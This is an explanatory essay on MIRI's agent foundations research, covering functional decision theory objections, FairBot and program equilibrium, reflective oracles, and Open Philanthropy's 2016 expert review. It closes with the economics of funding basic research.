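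Schwarz also thinks the functional theory is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. You will never be in such a situation again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

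In another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children. You are sure they would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed the functional theory. If followers of that theory didn't have children, you probably wouldn't exist, so the theory implies that you should have them. You end up worse off than a follower of the causal theory, who doesn't have children.

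Yudkowsky and Soares defend their functional theory mainly by its results, arguing that its followers end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one counts. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better, but across a whole population the people known to refuse do better because few try to blackmail them. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish followers of the functional theory often come out ahead by the second measure, but does not think it is the right test. An engineer could also get the same benefit by building an agent that follows the causal theory but is too proud to give in to blackmail or cares about its twin.

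In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had the three theories compete in simulated evolution. The simulation can show which theory spreads in a particular environment, but the dispute is partly about which environments should count.

### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents the best-known objection. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

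Under the functional theory, you should take the left box and burn. The reason is that if your procedure had chosen "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and planted no bomb, and you would have saved $100. This recommendation violates what MacAskill considers a basic requirement, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

Abram Demski of MIRI responded in comments on MacAskill's post. Demski argues that a policy should be judged by its prospects before the prediction is made. People who would take the left box save $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. Demski compares objecting to the exception to losing a bet at very good odds and deciding that it was a bad bet. MacAskill thinks functional decision theory assesses the wrong thing, because it can be best to be the kind of person who cooperates even if defecting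 is the right act in a particular case.

The verdict on the bomb case therefore depends on whether rationality belongs to single acts or to policies. Calculating payoffs can't settle that, because each side adds them up differently. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as at an impasse. Most of the debate has taken place on blogs and on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. MacAskill observed in 2019 that many people in that community took the functional theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not. Academic papers now discuss the theory, but few academics have adopted it.

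### When do two processes run the same procedure?

Another objection would matter even to someone happy to take the left box. Under the theory, an agent imagines its own output changing along with everything that depends on the same procedure, but the theory doesn't define when two physical processes are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and vice versa. It might be computing the negative of every answer, or it might be doing ordinary arithmetic in a country where people use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right. If the same is true of Newcomb's predictor, then whether she ran your procedure depends on how somebody interprets her workings, and so does the theory's advice.

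Many predictors don't run anything like your decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory then seems to treat the link between your choice and the prediction as mere correlation, and so to recommend taking both boxes. This is awkward because much of the theory's appeal comes from recommending one box, and the case for one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

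Soares and Levinstein wrote in 2017 that a full version of the theory would need an account of similarity between algorithms, which they left for later. Demski's replies to MacAskill don't provide one. Demski grants that taking both boxes may be right when the predictor is weak. On the calculators, Demski replies that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs there to be a fact about which computation a brain is running, for example to say whether an animal is suffering. This reply means the problem isn't unique to the theory, but it doesn't solve the problem.

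Researchers have made more progress on a neighbouring problem. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out what depends on that output "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. By that reasoning, if the procedure had recommended both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a round square.

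In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 2024 Amsterdam Colloquium, Kocurek argues that this problem is solvable. Most people don't know what procedure they follow, so they can suppose that whichever procedure they use recommends one box without supposing anything impossible. This solution doesn't work for a program that knows its own source code. For such programs, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean, but leaves the details open. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist who takes functional decision theory seriously without accepting it.

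None of this establishes when two processes share a procedure. On Kocurek's first reading, you imagine following a procedure that you may not actually have, but that doesn't determine whether your twin in the next room would have followed it too. Until someone answers the objection, the theory gives clear advice only in puzzles that specify which things depend on which.

### Programs that read each other's code

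The difficulty shrinks if the players are programs that can read each other's code, because a program can try to prove what its opponent will do without first deciding whether the two are "the same". Economists and computer scientists had studied such games since the 1980s. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later used such programs to define a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can gain by switching to a different one. Two copies of such a program cooperate even if they meet only once, but adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

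*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more robust program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it cannot be exploited.

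It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which stood in the way of a program that wanted to trust its successor, settles the matter in their favour:

1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. By the first program's rule, if B is provable, then A is true. By the second program's rule, if A is provable, then B is true.
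3. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by step 2 both are true.
4. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev had proved this first, in an unpublished draft. The result depends on how the rule is written. A program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect would, by the same argument, defect against its twin.

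Two FairBots will cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or, within limits, different formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect and do better. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

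PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for its extra check. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. An inconsistent system would prove that the defector cooperates, so confirming that FairBot defects requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a best program of this general type, but several natural definitions of "best" ran into obstacles.

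These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to extend the cooperation result to programs with limited resources. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, so the programme contributed a theorem to mainstream logic as well as applying one.

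Game theorists and computer scientists have continued this research. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites Barasz and colleagues, Critch, and a 2022 paper that Critch wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. The subject has also reached machine learning, where an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof to show that cooperation can be a stable outcome between programs that respond to each other's code.

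The connection with the wider field of cooperative AI is looser. The 2026 call for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists a 2023 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld and a paper by Critch and David Krueger among the work it builds on. Oesterheld has written on program equilibrium, but appearing on a long reading list is weak evidence of FairBot's influence.

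### Players who predict each other

Most players can't read each other's code and have to learn from experience. In game theory, a Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the others might be using, revises these probabilities as the game goes on and always chooses the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if a game is repeated forever, such players come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player's initial beliefs to give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth.

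The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best replies to their beliefs. Suppose each player considers every strategy a computer program could follow. No program can compute the best reply to that whole collection, so the players end up using strategies that none of them considered. Enlarging the collection tends to recreate the problem. Researchers found small collections that met the condition, and proved several theorems about why larger ones would not.

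In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The question is always whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

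That last rule prevents a paradox. Imagine a program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. No fixed answer can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Christiano and others had used similar leeway to deal with the liar sentence in probabilistic logic.

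With such an oracle, players can hold consistent beliefs about one another. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe a large collection of environments in which a player needs only the oracle to find its best strategy, so the environments can contain other players who reason the same way. But as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Its argument about convergence relied on players who pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best reply to all their beliefs together.

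Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof. Their collection contains every computable strategy and the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the collection. Players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game. If they don't know which game they are playing, they still come close to one by picking hypotheses at random. A program can't act as a reflective oracle, but it can approximate one with guesses that eventually come as close as one likes, though nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are. The result therefore answers a question in game theory but is far from a practical algorithm.

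### Embedded agents at Google

The most substantial recent use of this work is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google. It starts from a weakness in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. The theory assumes that an agent is separate from its environment and that the environment's rules stay the same. That assumption fails when several agents learn together, because each agent's environment includes the others, who keep changing and forming expectations about that agent. The paper cites Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* for the alternative, in which an agent models itself as part of its environment.

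Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. An agent that learns something about itself therefore also learns about others like it. The agents tend to make this connection because they start out believing that simple worlds are more likely, and a world of similar agents takes less information to describe than a world of dissimilar ones. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. The researchers define new kinds of equilibrium to describe the behaviour that groups of these agents settle into.

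The theory needs a grain of truth, since the agents must be able to consider worlds that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues provide it with reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction". They also cite earlier work by Barasz and colleagues and by Critch on cooperation between similar agents. That work assumed that the agents could see each other's code, but Meulemans and colleagues' agents can cooperate without seeing it.

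The Google team's agents reason evidentially, and Meulemans and colleagues defend this as the rational way for an embedded agent to choose. The team took up MIRI's question about embedded agents and one of MIRI's mathematical tools, but did not adopt functional decision theory, the decision theory that MIRI's researchers promoted most.

Researchers have taken up reflective oracles, but fairly narrowly. Both 2025 papers extend the theory of ideal agents developed by Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote both. Taylor, one of the oracle's inventors, co-wrote the first. Both papers are theoretical. Meulemans and colleagues discuss what their results imply for current AI systems, which can also predict their own actions and what they will observe, but they have not turned the idealised agent into a working product.

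### Time without a clock

Finite factored sets are a later idea about how to infer from data which of two things came first. Pearl's standard approach represents causes as arrows between variables that the researcher has already chosen. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) is inspired by Pearl's work but replaces the arrows with a structure in which any way of sorting the possible outcomes into groups can serve as a variable.

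Imagine two old log files, X and Y, which each record one digit per message, either 0 or 1. One file lists the digits as sent and the other as received, after noise had changed some of them, but nobody remembers which is which. The pairs occur with these frequencies:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 63% | 7% |
| X = 1 | 3% | 27% |

The two files are correlated, and an arrow from X to Y fits the table as well as an arrow from Y to X. But we can define a third variable, Z, for whether the two digits differ. They differ in 7 cases out of 70 when X is 0 and in 3 out of 30 when X is 1. Both rates are 10%, so Z is independent of X. Z is not independent of Y, because the digits differ in about 5% of cases when Y is 0 and about 21% when Y is 1. The natural explanation is that X is the sent digit and Z is the noise, which together produced Y.

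A finite factored set makes this reasoning precise. It is a finite set of possible outcomes with a list of basic factors, such that choosing a value for every factor picks out exactly one outcome. In the example, X and Z can be the factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X's history contains only X, while Y's contains X and Z. A variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history, so X comes before Y.

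Garrabrant's main theorem connects this structure to statistics. Under the theorem, two variables pass a test based on histories exactly when they are independent, given a third, under every probability distribution that the structure allows. A researcher can therefore use patterns of independence in data to rule out some orderings in time. As with Pearl's method, this works only if the independence is not a coincidence. In the example, slightly different frequencies would have removed the independence.

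Garrabrant published the paper on finite factored sets at MIRI in 2021, after all four Open Philanthropy grants, and it is unclear how much specialists in causal inference have used the idea. FairBot and the reflective oracle have had clearer academic use, but they date from 2014 and 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI anything. The grants therefore did not pay for the MIRI research on agents whose academic use is best documented.

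## How did experts and critics judge the work?

Open Philanthropy ran the fullest outside assessment of agent foundations in 2016, before its first research grant to MIRI. It works fairly well as an experiment in judging basic research because outside specialists and in-house advisers read the same papers, MIRI recorded its predictions in advance, and many of the reviews are public.

MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. The first was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-trust in the proof assistant HOL4. The other four were about logical uncertainty:

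- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on estimating answers that are too expensive to compute
- "Inductive Coherence", on giving probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on forecasting the results of calculations that take longer and longer to finish
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

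Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all worked on machine learning. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Each paper had two outside reviewers except the one on HOL, which had one because so few people had the right background. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and reviewed that.

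Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Finally, the advisers and the people responsible for the grant met for a day to compare impressions.

The outside reviewers had to judge how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers mainly had to judge whether the work would make AI safer. The outside reviewers' answers matter much more for the academic case.

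### The mathematics

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, it compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would do substantially better. The estimate covers only those five results, so it can't be compared directly with MIRI's budget.

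Opinions varied more widely than the summary shows. The HOL paper did very well in the reviews that Open Philanthropy published. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. It required rare levels of both metamathematical knowledge and software skill, and few people have both. The reviewer thought universities could train a few such people a year but mostly taught more fashionable subjects. Someone with the right background could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but the design decisions were harder. The reviewer also found the paper exceptionally well written and recommended supporting a follow-up.

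"Inductive Coherence" had a cooler reception. One reviewer thought that the theorems seemed correct but had five objections to the theory:

1. Nobody had explained why these particular properties were the ones that a good reasoner should have.
2. The method was extraordinarily slow.
3. Someone who had to stop the calculation early could probably not find out how close the current probability was to the final one.
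4. If a statement could be neither proved nor refuted, its final probability might not mean anything useful.
5. There was no obvious way to include what one already believed.

One reviewer, who was doing research on decisions with limited computing power, was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" but found the paper's choice of problem unexciting. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and found their problems equally unexciting. A second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. That reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but called the paper's significance largely subjective.

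Logical induction, which came later, answers the first objection well because most of its desirable properties follow from a single requirement, but it does not answer the second or third.

The paper on unbounded delays received the worst reviews. One reviewer found several gaps in the main proof and wrote that the result was unreliable as it stood but could probably be repaired. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the ideas in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other reviewer thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two.

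They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. The first reviewer listed many papers on learning from delayed feedback and pointed out that two of them already allowed delays to grow without limit. The second knew of no other work on unbounded delays. Both were specialists and both thought the paper minor, but their estimates of how much work it took differed by a factor of about ten. These disagreements are a reason not to put much weight on any single review of this kind of work.

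### Relevance to AI

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems on the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

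The advisers explained their reasoning in their reviews of the HOL paper. One expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so they would rarely run into the paradoxes that arise for a machine reasoning purely by proof. This adviser thought that if AI were based on proof, it would probably take much longer to arrive, and there would be easier ways round the problem. The adviser considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, though they admitted they were poorly qualified to judge it, and still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The second adviser also doubted that AI would face this obstacle, but thought anyone who considered the question easily settled had probably not engaged with the argument. They rated the paper about as promising as other proposals in AI safety.

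Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people would probably not understand in any principled way how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He used logic because it is the best tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". Unlike the advisers, he thought that AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first.

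The advisers' doubts about usefulness for AI safety don't count against the papers as logic. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" wrote that a lot of work in mathematical logic or theorem proving might be about equally useful for safety. That gives someone funding AI safety a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but it isn't a criticism to someone who already thinks logic deserves funding. However, the outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays were unenthusiastic on purely technical grounds.

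Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, and he had thought about related questions the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. He had also worked on some of MIRI's early results, so he may have been more sympathetic to the approach from the start.

### What the reviewers did not see

The sample was not representative of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know whether another new researcher would be worth funding, and it wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. These choices were sensible for a funder considering whether to pay for four to six more researchers, but they make the review less useful for judging the programme's best work.

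Open Philanthropy also left out of its review the paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on the grain of truth problem (how players in a game can all have reasonable beliefs about one another). MIRI had listed this paper among its top results, and had counted "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays as a single result. Open Philanthropy reviewed those two separately. MIRI's staff considered the omitted paper the only one they had sent that was written mainly for academic publication. Soares thought outside reviewers had at least a 40% chance of calling it good, a higher chance than he gave any of the papers they read.

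None of the five results concerned decision theory, and none of the professors were philosophers, although philosophers have worked on decision theory and logical uncertainty for decades. The review therefore provides little evidence about the half of the programme that deals with choices and agents, and no outside opinion on logical induction, the most important result in the other half.

### What MIRI expected

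Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI to predict how they would turn out. Soares replied with rough probabilities that an outside reviewer would consider each paper bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
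| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unfavourable |

Soares predicted the general mood correctly, but he wrongly expected that most reviewers would not understand the HOL paper. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. When a reviewer found gaps in the proof about delays, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

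Soares did foresee the complaint that the paper on delays ignored the standard methods of its field. One reviewer asked why the paper had not used the simplest one, in which a program consults many forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records. Soares replied that an example in the paper shows why this fails. Suppose one toss of a fair coin settles a batch of results, the next toss settles a bigger batch, and so on. After a long batch of heads, the forecaster who always says "heads" has an excellent record. The program therefore becomes almost certain of heads, although the next toss is still fair. The reviewer seems to have missed this example, which is easy to do when reading an unfamiliar paper for a funder.

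MIRI also told Open Philanthropy, more broadly, that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is true, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence, because good and bad work would both receive them. But the reviewer of the HOL paper was impressed without any such discussion. Dewey discussed the research at length, and Open Philanthropy was still not convinced that it was valuable.

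### Hard proofs and good questions

Soares's most important reply was that the reviewers had mostly judged how hard the proofs were, when the achievement was building the theory. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was compelling on its own, but argued that together they showed something surprising.

A good reasoner should respect the logical relations between statements. For example, if two statements can't both be true, the probabilities it assigns them should not add up to more than 1. It should also notice patterns. After seeing many digits of π, it should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 3 as a 5. "Inductive Coherence" describes a simple method for the first task, and the paper on delays describes one for the second. The two methods turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine their advantages led to logical induction. On this account,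 the difficult part was noticing that there were two problems and stating them precisely, and the proofs were easy after that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point before the review, in comments that Soares published with his own. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas in AI safety to have a simple core that takes about three paragraphs to explain and seems obvious to a reader who has not spent years on the problem. He cited Judea Pearl's causal models, whose central idea is simple, though proofs about it are not. He thought a complicated proof from MIRI usually meant that the researchers were still confused.

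The history of logical induction supports Soares to some extent, since it followed quickly from the two papers and is much better than either. A reviewer who saw only one of them could hardly have guessed that. But the reviewers did not look only at difficulty. Four of the five objections to "Inductive Coherence" are about whether the theory captures anything useful, and the first reviewer of the paper on delays asked several similar questions. Yudkowsky's argument has a different weakness. Even if the best ideas look simple, most simple ideas are not very important, so a reviewer who finds a paper easy has learned little about its importance. To tell which simple ideas are important, one has to see what other people later do with them.

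### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In 2017 it received a very positive review of logical induction and, mostly because of that review, made a much larger second grant.

Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer but described them as a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Others in the field considered the reviewer outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

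Open Philanthropy remained sceptical after the review, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It said that it would not generally make such a large grant on the strength of one review, but that this one mattered because of what it already liked about MIRI.

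The dozen earlier outside reviewers had not seen logical induction, so their reviews should not be counted as votes against the new reviewer's judgment of it. Logical induction was also a much stronger result than the two papers it grew out of. A funder that learns a group's latest work is far better than its earlier work should somewhat revise its opinion of the group.

How much weight one researcher's enthusiasm deserves depends partly on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one top researcher in 20 would be enthusiastic about an ordinary piece of work, and one in four about an important one. If a funder asks one researcher, who is enthusiastic, the odds that the work is important rise fivefold. But if it asks ten and considers only whether anyone is enthusiastic, ordinary work will pass about 40% of the time and important work about 94%, so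 a pass only slightly more than doubles the odds. Open Philanthropy did not say how many researchers it had approached, but its remark that it had previously found nobody comparable suggests that it had been looking for some time.

The review was more useful for Open Philanthropy's purpose than for an academic one. A funder willing to accept many failures for an occasional great success needs to know only that a great success is possible, and one excellent judge's enthusiasm can be enough to show that. An academic case for the work requires evidence that it is usually good. Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviewer's reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewer admired the mathematics itself or its promise for AI safety. The review is decent evidence that logical induction is good work, and it is consistent with the paper's acceptance at an academic conference. It is much weaker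 evidence about the research the grant would fund, most of which had little to do with logical induction.

### Do few citations mean poor research?

People had already been arguing about the quality of MIRI's research for years, with much less information. Scott Alexander's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) reports a long exchange on Tumblr. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had once done odd jobs for MIRI, mostly took its side, as did a member of its staff. The critic, who wrote under the pseudonym su3su2u1, had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning.

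The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's whole existence, and claimed that most physics students each publish that much in about half the time. One of the critic's own physics papers had more citations than everything MIRI had published in peer-reviewed journals. Most of MIRI's citations came from a small circle, especially the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on the same questions. The critic thought MIRI's papers on Löb's theorem were interesting and looked right, but they were drafts on MIRI's own website, and few mathematicians would pay attention to them until somebody had reviewed them.

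MIRI's defenders replied that it had turned to mathematics only in 2013 and had previously spent most of its effort on advocacy and on strategic questions, such as when to expect advanced AI, for which there were hardly any journals. They also said that researchers mainly cite others in their own field, that this field barely existed, and that MIRI was short of staff, especially people who could turn rough results into publishable papers. Some supporters went further and argued that academics who are judged by publications end up pursuing publications instead of progress, and that an institute with independent donors was lucky to avoid this. Alexander had some sympathy with that view. He had already spent weeks on forms for a small psychiatric study that he reckoned would take two hours without the paperwork.

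The critic was not persuaded, arguing that MIRI had described itself as a research institute long before 2013, so it could fairly be judged by its research. In the critic's view, citations mattered, prestige aside, because they show who is using an idea. Some important papers don't have many citations, but a paper can't become important if nobody uses it.

Two commenters distinguished between publishing a result and writing it up properly. Ilya Shpitser thought counting papers was silly, but that a mathematical result is "half-baked" until someone has prepared it for review, because doing so often reveals serious problems. A research mathematician who commented as Jadagul agreed that writing a proof out in full matters more than formal publication, and said a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document.

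The defenders were more convincing about the low citation counts. In 2014 MIRI's mathematical programme was about a year old, and new work in a tiny field will have few citations whether it is good or bad. The stronger criticism was that nobody independent had checked the results. Such checking proved important two years later, when an outside specialist reviewing the work for Open Philanthropy found the gaps in the proof about delays after MIRI had already put the paper online.

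This kind of research is still hard to check independently. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a new journal on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), describes feedback on papers in online forums as very uneven. A few papers get close scrutiny, but all except the most popular often get no deep review by experts, who generally aren't rewarded for their time. According to *An alignment journal coming soon*, the new journal will pay its reviewers and credit them by name. The 2016 review therefore gave MIRI's papers more expert attention than most work in the field receives, though it was not meant as a substitute for a journal.

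The critic's own test can now be applied to more than a decade of later research. Researchers outside MIRI, including game theorists and a team at Google, have used FairBot, reflective oracles and the grain of truth paper. Logical induction has also had some academic use. Citation counts are modest, but they leave out most of the discussion, which takes place on forums.

Citation counts and expert opinion point to different papers as the best. The HOL paper, which the 2016 reviewers admired most, seems to have only about ten citations. Very few people have needed it, so a low count is poor evidence that a piece of logic was badly done. The paper on the grain of truth problem, which Open Philanthropy chose not to send to the reviewers, became the starting point for a fuller solution in 2025.

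## What does basic research return to society, and does that hold for logic?

A funder could agree that MIRI's best papers are good logic and still ask what society gets for the money. Economists' standard answer for research in general is that society gets back far more than it spends, but private firms will not spend enough on it.

### Why markets pay for too little research

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a competitive market will produce too little basic research. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) makes the same argument for every kind of invention. It treats research as the production of information and gives three reasons why the market will produce too little of it.

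One is risk. A firm can't know in advance what it will find, and it can't insure itself against finding nothing, because an insured laboratory would have less reason to succeed.

Whoever makes a discovery also captures only part of its value. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, everyone who then uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does an inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals. No patent system could make them all pay the discoverer. Selling the information directly is also hard, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay.

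The last reason is that information costs almost nothing to share. Once somebody has proved a theorem, a million people can use it at no more cost than one, so the ideal price is zero. But at that price nobody can make a living by selling theorems. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

Arrow thought all this applied most strongly to basic research. Its results are used mainly in further research, where their value is hardest to estimate and to charge for. He concluded that governments, universities and other nonprofit bodies have to pay for it, and he wanted research institutes with philanthropic money to play a more active part.

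The argument applies well to logic, since nobody can sell a theorem such as Löb's. But it shows only that markets spend too little on basic research as a whole. It doesn't show which research deserves more funding, or whether universities and science agencies already fill the gap in a particular field.

Nelson later became dissatisfied with the argument for a similar reason. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he objects that identifying market failures explains little about why universities do research well. He also came to believe that most modern science, including most university science, is in fields aimed at practical problems, such as computer science and cancer research. When industrial research managers were asked in two surveys which academic fields had helped them most, they mostly named fields of this kind.

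MIRI also had a practical problem in view, but nobody had a self-improving program that its logicians could learn from. Nelson's example of how a working technology can improve theory is the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley revised the physics of semiconductors as a result.

### Thirteen dollars for one

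Estimates of the social return on research, meaning the benefit to everyone and not only to those who funded or did it, are usually high. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) make an unusually simple estimate by asking what would happen if a country stopped all research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects.

The country would save a year's research spending. In return it would reach every later level of income a year late, so it would be poorer in every future year by one year's growth. The benefit from each dollar of research is therefore

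(*g* / *r*) ÷ (*x* / *y*).

Here *x* / *y* is research spending as a share of national income, and *g* is the yearly growth of income per person. The discount rate *r* is the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Dividing *g* by *r* gives the present value of being richer by *g* forever.

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of national income. A permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05 = 0.36, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing that by 0.027 gives 13.3, so each dollar of research brings $13.30 of benefit. Because the calculation uses national totals, it includes the cost of failed projects and duplicated work.

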